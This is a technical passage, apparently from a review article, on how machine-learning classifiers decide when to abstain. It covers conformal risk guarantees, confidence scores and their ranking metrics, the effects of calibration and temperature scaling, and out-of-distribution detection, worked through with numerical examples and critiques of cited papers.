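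The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, show why a safety margin is necessary. To guarantee an error rate of at most 2%, the algorithm chose a threshold that accepted about 1,000 of 5,000 examples, with an error rate of 1.19%. On the test images, the error rate was 1.87%, well above the 1.19% but still within the guarantee.

A low selective risk is of little use if the system hardly ever answers. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) therefore calculate limits for selective risk, coverage and overall usefulness together, correcting for the search over a grid of thresholds. For example, if a system accepts 500 of 1,000 inputs, the exact binomial method gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 47% for its true coverage. If no threshold meets the requirements, their algorithm reports that the task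 is infeasible. It certified 22 percentage points more coverage than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality on one image segmentation task, but the Hoeffding-based method did better on another.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods assume that the known examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The exact form of conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels that omits the true label with probability ε, which the user chooses.

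Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use this to build an abstaining classifier for two classes. It releases a label when the set contains exactly one, and it rejects the input when the set contains both labels or neither. The error rate among the released labels is not ε. An empty set always omits the true label and a set with both labels never does, so

ε = P(empty) + P(single) × (error rate of single labels),

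and therefore

error rate of single labels = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single).

If no set is empty and only half the sets contain a single label, an ε of 5% means 10% of the released labels are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say that earlier papers used incorrect or incomplete versions of this formula.

For the two normal distributions, strangeness is again measured as distance from the class mean, and ε is 5%. The procedure rejects measurements between −0.96 and 0.96, where it keeps both labels, and those beyond 2.96 on either side, where it keeps neither. It releases a label for 51.6% of inputs, and 4.8% of these labels are wrong. Chow's rule has an error rate of 4.3% at the same coverage, because it does not reject extreme measurements, whose labels are almost certain. The conformal version has a slightly higher error rate on ID inputs but gives some protection against strange ones.

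Users can estimate the error rate of the released labels without knowing the new inputs' true labels. Suppose 1,000 new inputs produce 25 empty sets and 516 single labels. About 50 of the 1,000 sets should omit the true label, and the empty sets are 25 of these. The other 25 must be wrong single labels, which gives an error rate of 25/516, or 4.8%.

The exact formula applies when the system learns the true label after every prediction. In most applications, developers calibrate once and then make many predictions. To guarantee ε with a permitted chance of failure δ, they have to run the procedure at the stricter level

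ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h)),

where h is the number of calibration examples. With 500 examples and δ at 5%, the correction is 5.5 percentage points, so a guarantee of 5% is impossible. With 5,000 examples it is 1.7 points. (The paper's printed limit for single labels also uses the stricter level in the numerator, which makes the limit too low. Its derivation supports only the original ε there.)

Some rejection rates may also be impossible to achieve. In one test with a nearest-neighbour method, at most about 40% of the sets contained a single label, so the classifier had to reject at least about 60% of inputs whatever ε the user chose.

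Other conformal methods control the selective risk directly. The difficulty is that a stricter threshold can raise the selective risk: if the next input to go had a correct label, errors make up a larger share of what remains. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, begins by rewriting the target. Let A be 1 if the system accepts an input and 0 otherwise, and let L be 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The selective risk is at most α exactly when

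E[A(L − α)] ≤ 0.

His method picks the lowest threshold that meets this condition on the calibration data. On average over calibration sets, the result can exceed the target by a margin that depends on how far removing a single example moves the threshold. If the score ranks inputs well, the threshold moves little and the margin is small.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on accepted images. The plain method's accuracy was slightly below 90%. Adding a correction of 0.6 percentage points, estimated by resampling the calibration data, brought it slightly above 90%, though Angelopoulos has not proved that this estimate is reliable. The method from *Learn then Test* was much more conservative, and its results varied more from one calibration set to another.

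The difference in caution comes mostly from the type of guarantee. *Learn then Test* limits the chance that a particular calibration set will produce an unsafe threshold, whereas Angelopoulos limits the error rate averaged over many possible calibration sets. That average can meet the target even if a large share of calibration sets lead to error rates above it. A hospital that calibrates a system once and uses it for a year therefore has more reason to want the stricter guarantee of *Learn then Test*.

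A condition on averages can be much weaker than a binomial limit at 95% confidence. The algorithm in *LEC* (2025), whose title refers to "linear expectation constraints", accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is below the target error rate α times the number of accepted inputs. Five errors in 500 would pass for any target above 1.2%, while the binomial limit would require a target of 2.1%.

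Choosing which inputs to accept can break exchangeability. If developers set the acceptance threshold using only the calibration examples, the new input is no longer interchangeable with those examples because it had no influence on the threshold. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) solves this by including the new input's score when setting the threshold, which requires no label but means recalculating for every input. The paper also offers a faster version that uses a fixed threshold and gives a guarantee with high probability. In the paper's tests, the two versions performed almost identically, though the faster one was slightly more conservative.

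### Inputs from outside the sampled distribution

All these guarantees assume that future inputs and the held-out data are exchangeable or drawn independently from the same distribution. Yu and Liu state that they do not claim robustness to distribution shift.

A small share of OOD inputs can raise a classifier's error rate well above the level guaranteed for ID inputs. Suppose that 5% of a deployed classifier's inputs belong to none of its classes, so any label it gives them is wrong. Suppose also that it accepts half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs, and that its error rate on accepted ID inputs is 1%. Out of 10,000 inputs, it accepts 4,750 ID inputs and 250 OOD inputs. It mislabels an average of 47.5 of the accepted ID inputs and all 250 of the accepted OOD inputs, so its error rate on accepted inputs is 297.5/5,000, or 5.95%.

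The 1% figure still holds for ID inputs, but the classifier now also receives OOD inputs. Better abstention on ID inputs would hardly help, because the overall error rate would still be 5% even with no errors on accepted ID inputs. Rejecting more OOD inputs would help much more. If the classifier accepted only 10% of them, the overall error rate would fall to 2.0%. If it accepted 80% of them because it was confident about unfamiliar classes, the rate would rise to 8.7%.

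Covariate shift is less damaging because some labels for OOD inputs are then correct. If 80% of the labels on the 250 accepted OOD inputs were right, the overall error rate would be 1.95%. Covariate shift also leaves the posterior at each input unchanged. If the designer knows the true posterior and sets d = 0.1, Chow's rule never releases a prediction with more than a 10% chance of error, so the selective risk cannot exceed 10% for any mix of inputs. It can still rise above the average of 3.7%, and would be close to 10% if most new measurements fell just beyond 1.10.

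Chow's rule does not protect against the faulty sensor, because at a reading of 8 it outputs the near-certain label for any realistic value of d. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule with an additional term for OOD inputs.

OOD inputs can also corrupt the estimate of the error rate from conformal sets. Suppose ten faulty readings of 8 join the batch of 1,000 inputs. Each produces an empty set, so there are now 35 empty sets among 1,010 inputs. The estimated error rate of the released labels falls from 4.8% to 3.0%, although those labels have not changed. With thirty faulty readings the estimate is negative, so the user can at least see that something is wrong.

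## Confidence scores and how well they rank errors

Chow's rule requires the probability that a label is wrong. The designer can calculate this for the two normal distributions but not for photographs, so developers use a confidence score instead, which should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. Let η_h(x) be the true probability that the classifier h labels the input x correctly. A score that ranks inputs in the same order as η_h gives the lowest possible selective risk at every coverage.

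### Scores from a single network

MSP is the simplest score. If the softmax probabilities equal the true class posterior, MSP equals η_h and its ranking is perfect. Real networks only approximate the posterior, and many are overconfident.

Entropy uses all the softmax probabilities and is highest when they are equal. It can disagree with MSP even when the probabilities are exact. Suppose one photograph has probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The predicted label is more likely to be right for the first photograph, and MSP ranks that photograph higher. But the first photograph has higher entropy (1.00 against 0.69), so a system that rejects high entropy would withhold that photograph's label first. If all errors are equally bad, MSP is the better score when the probabilities are exact.

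A third score is the logit margin, the difference between the two largest logits, which are the raw outputs that enter the softmax. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) credits this score to Liang and colleagues. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities. When the other classes have almost no probability, it ranks inputs as MSP does. Otherwise it can rank inputs wrongly. For example, a photograph with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 for its top two classes has a smaller margin than one with 0.40 for the top class and 0.10 for each of six others, although the first photograph's top label is more likely to be right.

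These scores depend only on the network's final outputs. If two photographs produce the same logits, they get the same value on each of the three scores, even if the predicted label for one is much more likely to be wrong.

### Several networks, or several stages of one

To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points, average their softmax probabilities, and use the largest average as the confidence score. If four networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph and a fifth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.80, and the photograph drops in the ranking. The drawback is that five networks need about five times as much computation as one, both for training and for every prediction.

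Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes a cheaper method that needs only one training run. Developers save T copies of the network during training, known as checkpoints, and compare each checkpoint's label with the final one. The score is

Σ (t/T)ᵏ aₜ, with the sum running from t = 1 to T,

where aₜ is 1 if checkpoint t gives a different label and 0 if it gives the same one. A larger k gives late disagreements more weight relative to early ones. With five checkpoints and k = 1, an input whose label differed only at the first checkpoint scores 0.2, and one whose label differed at the third and fourth scores 1.4. The system rejects inputs with high scores.

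Checkpoints have a further advantage when the training data are personal. Differentially private training limits the influence of each example and adds noise, so that the trained network reveals little about any one person. Each further training run on the same data reveals more, so an ensemble of M networks must train each member under a roughly √M times stricter limit to stay within the same overall privacy limit. Checkpoints from a single private run add no further privacy loss. In Rabanser's tests, his checkpoint method gave the best results under privacy constraints, especially strict ones.

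### Networks trained to reject

Developers can also train a network to reject inputs. SelectiveNet, a later method by Geifman and El-Yaniv, adds an output that accepts or rejects each input, and trains it together with the classifier for a chosen coverage. Because each training run targets one coverage, spanning the full range takes several runs.

Two other methods add an "abstain" output to the ordinary classes. Deep Gamblers treats the outputs as a gambler's division of money between bets on the classes and a reserve, and uses the reserve as the rejection score. Self-adaptive training keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training example and uses it to adjust the targets of uncertain examples.

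All three methods learn when to reject from the training data, so they do not learn to abstain where the labels are systematically wrong. They also change the classifier itself, so a lower selective risk may come from fewer errors overall rather than from a better choice of what to reject.

### Likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh treat abstention as a statistical test of whether the classifier's label is right or wrong. Let p_c be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and p_w the density of those it labels wrongly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), in the sense that no other score accepts fewer wrong labels while rejecting the same share of right ones.

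Bayes' rule shows how this ratio relates to η_h. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, then

p_c(x)/p_w(x) = [η_h(x) / (1 − η_h(x))] × [(1 − a)/a].

The second factor is the same for every input, so the ratio and η_h rank inputs identically. The lemma therefore gives the same ideal ranking as Chow's rule. The overall density of x cancels, so an ideal score for ID errors ignores how common an input is. For the two normal distributions, such a score assigns almost complete confidence to a reading of 8.

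The lemma suggests new ways to estimate the ranking. Heng and Soh propose two scores, both based on the features that a network computes in one of its last layers. Their Δ-KNN score is ln v − ln u, where u is the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest correctly classified training example, and v is the distance to its k-th nearest misclassified one. In d dimensions, the density of each group around a point is roughly inversely proportional to the d-th power of the corresponding distance. With enough examples, the score is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio divided by d, plus a constant.

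The second score, Δ-MDS, assumes the features follow normal distributions. It estimates class means and a shared covariance separately for correctly and incorrectly classified examples, then compares the input's distances from the two sets of means.

Both scores need misclassified training examples. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly misclassifies few of those examples, and those few may not resemble the errors it makes on new inputs.

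### Confident errors

An error with very high confidence harms the ranking most, because a threshold removes it only after removing nearly every other prediction. Some confident errors are unavoidable. For the two normal distributions, the classifier mislabels 0.8% of measurements above 2 or below −2. Correctly and incorrectly labeled cases can have the same measurement there, so no score computed from the measurement can separate them.

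Other confident errors come from the classifier. Rabanser gives an example with 1,000 points around the origin from one class and a single point, about ten units away, from another. Ordinary logistic regression separates them. Three versions trained with differential privacy all mislabel the single point, and the versions with stronger privacy are more confident in the wrong label, which makes MSP less useful for catching the error.

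Combining several networks helps only when they disagree. If all five members of an ensemble give the wrong label a probability of 0.99, so does their average. Guo's 66 ImageNet classifiers had many errors in common, although many of these came from mislabelled images. Checkpoints have the same weakness if the network learns a mistake early and keeps it. Agreement between repeated answers from one language model has it too, because the model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) acknowledge in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*.

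A likelihood-ratio score can catch some confident errors because it uses the classifier's past mistakes. In Rabanser's example, a new point near the lone one would be close to a misclassified training example and far from all the correctly classified examples. Δ-KNN would reject the new point if k were 1. With the k of 25 to 50 that Heng and Soh recommend, a single past mistake is not enough to cause a rejection.

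### Measuring a ranking

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. To draw it, developers sort the test predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and record the error rate among those accepted so far. Suppose ten predictions include two errors, at ranks 2 and 10. The selective risk is 0 after one prediction, 1/2 after two and 1/3 after three. It keeps falling, to 1/9 after nine, and the last prediction raises it to 1/5.

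Researchers summarise such a list in several ways:

- AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the ten selective risks, here 0.203. Putting the predictions in random order would give 0.2 on average, the overall error rate.
- Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of the ideal order, which puts both errors last. That order has an AURC of 0.031, so the excess is 0.172.
- Normalised AURC, which Heng and Soh also report, divides the excess by the excess expected from a random order. An ideal order gets 0 and a random one gets 1 on average. The list gets 1.02.
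- AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, counts the accepted errors as a share of all ten predictions instead of only the accepted ones. This share is 0 after one prediction, 0.1 after two to nine and 0.2 after ten, so its average is 0.100.
- Failure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random error. The list has 16 such pairs, and nine are in the right order, which gives 0.56. A random order gives 0.5 on average.

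The next table compares this list, A, with two others of the same length. List B has two errors in other positions, and list C has one.

| Measure | A: errors at ranks 2 and 10 | B: errors at ranks 5 and 7 | C: error at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.203 | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Excess AURC | 0.172 | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Normalised AURC | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

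AURC strongly penalises confident errors, which is why A scores much worse than B. In a list of ten, an error at rank 1, the most confident prediction, adds 0.293 to AURC, while an error at rank 10 adds only 0.010. The corresponding figures for AUGRC are 0.10 and 0.01. Rabanser and Papernot say that Traub and colleagues introduced AUGRC in 2024 to reduce the influence of low coverages. AUGRC and failure AUROC both score A and B equally. The two metrics always order lists the same way when the error rate is the same. With two errors in ten, for example, AUGRC is 0.03 + 0.16 × (1 − AUROC).

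List C has the best AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC because it contains only one error, but its ranking is worse than random by failure AUROC. Excess AURC removes only part of an accurate classifier's advantage. Failure AUROC and normalised AURC are therefore better for comparing confidence scores across classifiers with different error rates. AURC or AUGRC is more suitable for choosing a complete system, where accuracy matters as well as ranking.

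If developers already know the coverage, they should compare the selective risk at that coverage. At 40% coverage, the error rate is 25% for list A and 0% for list B. At 80% the order reverses, with 12.5% for A and 25% for B.

Heng and Soh report AURC for two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, on ImageNet and for a language classifier they trained on Amazon product reviews. CLIP matches pictures with written class names, and EVA is a network trained on labelled images.

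| Score | CLIP, AURC × 100 | EVA, AURC × 100 | Amazon Reviews, AURC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (a variant of it for CLIP) | 9.08 | 3.32 | 12.2 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 2.33 | 12.4 |
| Δ-MDS | 5.00 | 2.56 | 12.7 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 2.60 | 12.4 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 4.13 | 2.26 | 12.2 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 3.98 | 2.31 | 12.0 |

The likelihood-ratio scores clearly beat MSP on images, but the much simpler logit margin achieves most of the improvement. For EVA, the margin alone lowers the figure from 3.32 to 2.33, and adding Δ-MDS lowers it only to 2.26. For the reviews, every score in the table is within 0.7 of MSP. On CLIP, the gain from adding Δ-KNN to the margin depends on labelled data. With only 0.1% of the labelled images, about one per class, the combination scored 4.81, practically the same as the margin alone.

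Heng and Soh prove each score optimal under its own assumptions. If two scores were optimal for the same classifier, they would rank all inputs identically, and adding them would not change the ranking. The combinations work best, which shows how far the individual scores are from the ideal.

### The gap to the ideal curve

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a selective classifier falls short of perfection at each coverage. If a classifier has accuracy a without abstaining, its ideal accuracy at coverage c is

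min(1, a/c).

A classifier with 80% accuracy could ideally release 80% of its predictions without an error. Higher coverage must include errors, so its ideal accuracy at 90% coverage is 89%. The selective classification gap, Δ(c), is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. The area under the gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

When classes overlap, no real system can reach the ideal curve. The best rule for the two normal distributions has an accuracy of 84.1%, so the ideal curve has no errors at 80% coverage, but the best possible system still errs on 9.8% of the predictions it releases. The ideal curve requires knowing which predictions are wrong, whereas even a perfect confidence score gives only the probability that each one is wrong.

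Let A be the set of inputs that the system accepts, and let A* be an equally large set with the highest values of η_h. The gap then splits exactly into two parts:

Δ(c) = [min(1, a/c) − E(η_h | A*)] + [E(η_h | A*) − E(η_h | A)].

When a classifier abstains on the inputs it is least confident about, its error rate on the rest has two parts, the errors that would remain under ideal ranking and the extra errors caused by misranking. Suppose the classifier has a 95% chance of labeling an input correctly in one half of the data and a 65% chance in the other half. At 50% coverage, ideal ranking accepts only the first half and reaches 95% accuracy. A weaker score that takes two-thirds of its accepted inputs from the first half and one-third from the second reaches 85%. Of the resulting 15% error rate, 5 percentage points would remain under ideal ranking and 10 come from misranking.

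Rabanser and Papernot go further and divide the gap among five sources. For two classes, with η(x) the probability of class 1, their bound adds the following terms:

- Bayes noise: the average of 1 − max{η, 1 − η} over the accepted inputs.
- Approximation error: the average of |η_h − η| over the accepted inputs.
- Ranking error: the loss from misranking in the exact split.
- Statistical noise: C√(ln(1/δ)/n), which allows for a test set of only n examples, where C is a constant and δ is the permitted chance of failure.
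- A remainder for faulty optimisation and distribution shift.

The bound is wrong as printed. Suppose that class 1 has probability 0.1 at every input and the classifier always answers 1. Its accuracy is 0.1 at every coverage, while the ideal accuracy at low coverage is 1, so the gap is 0.9. The Bayes term is 0.1. The approximation term is zero because η_h equals η whenever the classifier answers 1, and the ranking term is zero because the classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every input. With unlimited test data and no shift, the terms add up to 0.1, which is less than the gap.

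The approximation term as printed doesn't measure approximation error, because it equals 0.8 even when the classifier always answers 0, which is the best possible rule here. The extended proof in the appendix and Rabanser's thesis use the same definition.

Defining approximation error as the excess error over the best rule, max{η, 1 − η} − η_h, makes the inequality hold. In the example, this term is 0.8 and the total is 0.9, as required.

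The repaired terms still do not sum exactly to the gap. The Bayes and approximation terms now add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so the ranking term counts part of the shortfall a second time. In the example with 95% and 65%, the repaired bound is 25 percentage points for a gap of 15. Averaging the first two terms over A* instead of A removes the double counting. They then add up to 5 points, the ranking term is 10, and the total equals the gap at any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy.

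### What makes the gap larger

The experiments do not depend on the faulty term. Rabanser and Papernot first used two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, where they could control the noise and the type of model. More noise lowered the accuracy at each coverage, and a model limited to a straight boundary had a larger gap than a small neural network. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car photographs, larger networks came closer to their ideal curves than a small one. The curves were lower for CIFAR images on which human labellers disagreed more.

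They also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The last column of the table is calculated here from their figures, using the fact that, with many predictions, a random ranking has an excess AURC of a × ln(1/a).

| Test and model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
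|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model has a smaller gap, as Rabanser and Papernot observe. But its normalised AURC is the same on one test and slightly worse on the other, so the gap shrank because the larger model makes fewer errors, not because its confidence scores rank them better.

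The same problem affects their comparison of easy and noisy questions. The smaller model had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking never has an expected excess above 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so the ranking on the noisy questions was close to random. The low figure for the easy questions is weaker evidence of good ranking. If the model answered 95% of them correctly, a random ranking would have an excess of 0.049, and 0.018 would be no better in proportion than the model's result on the full test. The split also relied on how well human and model answers agreed, so the noisiest quarter may include clear questions that are hard for models.

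In another comparison on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, and self-adaptive training reduced it slightly. Rabanser and Papernot attribute both results to better ranking. Their explanation is plausible, but averaging several networks usually improves accuracy too, and excess AURC cannot separate the two effects.

### Why calibration need not improve the ranking

A score is calibrated if 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A calibrated score can still be useless for ranking. For the two normal distributions, a classifier that reports 84.1% confidence for every measurement is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 84.1% of the time, but identical scores cannot rank the measurements. Conversely, halving every true confidence ruins the calibration but does not change the ranking.

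Heng and Soh's theorem that maximum softmax probability (MSP) is optimal for a calibrated network assumes a stronger form of calibration than usual. It requires MSP to equal the probability that the predicted label is correct at every input, whereas ordinary calibration requires only that the two agree on average among inputs with the same confidence.

Developers often calibrate a trained network by passing its confidence score through a function fitted on held-out data. If the function is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of inputs and therefore the risk-coverage curve. The threshold for each level of coverage changes, but this matters only if the system applies Chow's threshold of 1 − d directly.

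Zollo and colleagues recalibrated the confidence scores of nine language models on five sets of questions. They started with the average probability of the words in an answer and adjusted it with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function. In place of correctness labels, they used agreement between two answers to the same question. The average calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.069, but failure AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.655 to 0.647. This loss is unsurprising because each step gives a range of different scores the same value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, which sorts scores into a few groups, because it also creates ties, and the system has to choose at random among tied inputs.

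New information can improve the ranking. When Zollo and colleagues trained a score on the model's internal features, failure AUROC rose to 0.708. Using the share of 100 further answers that agreed with the first one as the score gave an AUROC of 0.836. This agreement score ranked errors far better than the adjusted word probabilities did, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.090 compared with 0.069.

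Checking calibration within subgroups can also reveal ranking errors. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to every photograph in a set of pet photographs and is right on 90% of them. One-tenth of the photographs show unusual views, and the classifier is right on 45% of these and 95% of the rest. Its confidence is calibrated overall, but if the score took the view into account, the classifier would reject the unusual photographs first.

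Rabanser and Papernot looked for information that confidence scores miss by training a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the network learned little beyond what the classifier's confidence already captured. On CIFAR-100, it had a clear advantage over MSP, but not over ensembles or self-adaptive training. On the car photographs, it had almost no advantage over the ensemble but a larger one over the other methods. These results suggest misranking but are not conclusive, because the advantage was measured by squared error, which also falls when a predictor corrects overconfidence without changing the ranking.

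### When temperature scaling changes the order

Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. With two classes, MSP depends only on the logit margin, so temperature scaling cannot change the ranking. With three or more classes it can:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
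| 2, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

MSP ranks the second input higher at T = 1 and the first higher at T = 10, because changing the temperature changes what the ranking depends on. When T is close to zero, MSP ranks inputs by the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, which is 0.1 for the first input and 1 for the second. When T is very large, MSP ranks them by how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, which is 4.0 for the first and 0.7 for the second.

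How many pairs of inputs swap order depends on the network and the chosen temperature. The two inputs in the table have equal confidence at T ≈ 1.3, and every higher temperature reverses their original order. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect only a vanishingly small share of inputs, but this doesn't follow from their premise that two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the car photographs are better evidence, because temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap.

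This may explain two findings that Rabanser and Papernot describe as conflicting. Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue that calibration can make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues (2023) find that temperature scaling can improve it. Both can be right, because the new ranking may be better for one network and worse for another. Calibration also includes methods that change how the network trains. These can alter its errors as well as its ranking, so a finding about them need not apply to temperature scaling.

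Heng and Soh's results suggest that calibration's effect on ranking could depend on whether it raises or lowers the temperature. For EVA, the logit margin ranks errors much better than MSP, so a lower temperature would probably improve the MSP ranking. For a network with a ranking like EVA's, calibration would probably improve the ranking if the network is underconfident, because it lowers the temperature, and could worsen it if the network is overconfident, because it raises the temperature. On the Amazon reviews, where MSP does slightly better than the margin, the effect could be the reverse.

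Developers can avoid this conflict by handling ranking and calibration separately. They can first choose the temperature that gives the lowest selective risk on held-out data, or use a different score. They can then calibrate the resulting scores with a strictly increasing function, which leaves their order unchanged.

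## How out-of-distribution detection works and why it answers another question

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch the faulty sensor's reading of 8, which even a perfect ranking of in-distribution (ID) errors does not catch. The detector should accept as few OOD inputs as possible while wrongly flagging at most a set share b of ID inputs.

### The density ratio

Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of ID and OOD inputs at x. Flagging the inputs near x catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_out(x) and uses up the allowance for false alarms in proportion to p_in(x). The detector therefore catches the most if it starts where p_out(x)/p_in(x) is highest and continues until it has used up the allowance. The best rule is to

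flag x if p_out(x) / p_in(x) > τ,

with τ set so that the rule flags exactly a share b of ID inputs. Everything this rule flags yields more than τ units of OOD probability per unit of false alarms, and everything it accepts yields at most τ. Another detector with the same allowance can only swap better catches for worse ones.

This is again the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Heng and Soh apply to correct and wrong labels. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) traces the comparison of the two densities to Bishop and derives the same ranking from Bayes' rule. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, the odds that x is OOD are the density ratio times α/(1 − α).

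The rule does not depend on whether the classifier is right. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ratio depends on neither the probabilities of the labels nor the loss assigned to an error. If developers relabelled their cat and dog photographs as "indoors" and "outdoors" and trained a new classifier on them, the best OOD detector would stay the same, although the best abstention rule would change completely.

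In practice nobody knows p_out, and the best rule changes with it. Suppose that, for the two normal distributions, we allow a false alarm rate of 5%. If the faulty sensor's readings are spread evenly between −10 and 10, p_out is constant over that range, and the best detector flags the readings with the lowest ID density, those beyond 2.65 on either side. It catches 74% of the faulty readings. Now suppose that the sensor sticks near zero instead, and its readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The best detector then flags readings between −0.10 and 0.10, where ID density is highest, and catches 70% of the faulty ones, while the first detector would catch practically none.

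*Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) notes that the lemma needs a fully specified alternative. Without one, no single test is best against every possibility. Every practical detector therefore relies on some assumption about p_out, even if its designers never state it.

### Correct labels on foreign inputs

The table shows the four ways an input's source and its label's reliability can combine for a cat-and-dog classifier trained only on sharp photographs.

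| | Prediction reliable | Prediction unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ID) | A sharp photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | A dog seen from behind, labelled "cat" |
| Foreign (OOD) | A blurred photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An aeroplane, labelled "dog" |

A perfect OOD detector flags the inputs in the bottom row, while a system designed only to avoid wrong labels withholds predictions for those in the right-hand column. The two systems differ on the dog seen from behind and on the blurred cat, whose correct label the detector would discard.

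The blurred cat is a case of covariate shift. Li and colleagues argue that developers often want a classifier to cope with such changes, not just flag them, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner. They add that designers build networks to give the same prediction when an image changes in unimportant ways. The better a network copes with blur, the harder it is to detect blur from its predictions.

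### Scores from logits

The simplest OOD detectors use the outputs of an ordinary classifier. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags an input when no class gets a high probability. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it loses their overall level. Two other scores keep it. The maximum logit is the largest raw output, and the energy is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x)), with the sum running over the classes c,

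where f_c(x) is the logit of class c. A high energy counts as a sign of an OOD input. For example, the logits 9, 1, 1 and the logits 4, −4, −4 both give an MSP of 0.999, but the energies are −9.0 and −4.0. If foreign inputs produce weak logits, the energy can separate two inputs that look identical to MSP.

These scores need no further training and no stored examples. They assume that a network produces smaller or more evenly spread logits for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that MSP and the maximum logit often perform similarly on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but that the maximum logit can be much better on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

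### Scores from features

Other detectors compare the network's internal features for a new input with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis score starts by computing the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. For a new input with features z, it then takes the smallest value of

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

over the classes. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual spread in its direction, so a small deviation counts heavily where training examples hardly vary. Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the classes. They store the training features and use the distance from the new input to its closest stored examples.

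Residual scores measure variation that the training data lack. If the training features all lie close to a plane in three-dimensional space, a new input can project onto the middle of the "cat" cluster and still lie far above the plane. The score is its distance from the plane. ViM (virtual-logit matching) turns this distance into an extra logit and compares it with the logits of the real classes.

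Feature scores use more information than logit scores, but they assume that the network's features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that the chosen distance gives enough weight to those differences. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors in effect estimate the in-distribution density of the features and treat the out-of-distribution density, p_out, as uniform. The scale of the features also matters. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the Mahalanobis score was unstable on ImageNet in early tests, and later work fixed much of the problem by normalising the features.

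### Density models

A density model doesn't need the classifier or its labels. Developers train a generative model on ID inputs, use it to estimate p_in(x), and flag inputs with a low estimate. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that this gives the best possible ranking if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space in which the model measures density. The faulty sensor with evenly spread readings meets that condition. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to distinguishing them from uniform noise. They doubt that this task teaches a model much about photographs of unfamiliar objects.

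Whether a density is uniform also depends on how developers describe the input. Suppose a training set contains squares with side lengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. All the squares have the same density when measured by side length, but small squares have a higher density than large ones when measured by area, so a density model that uses area would flag the largest squares first. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio p_out/p_in does not change with the description.

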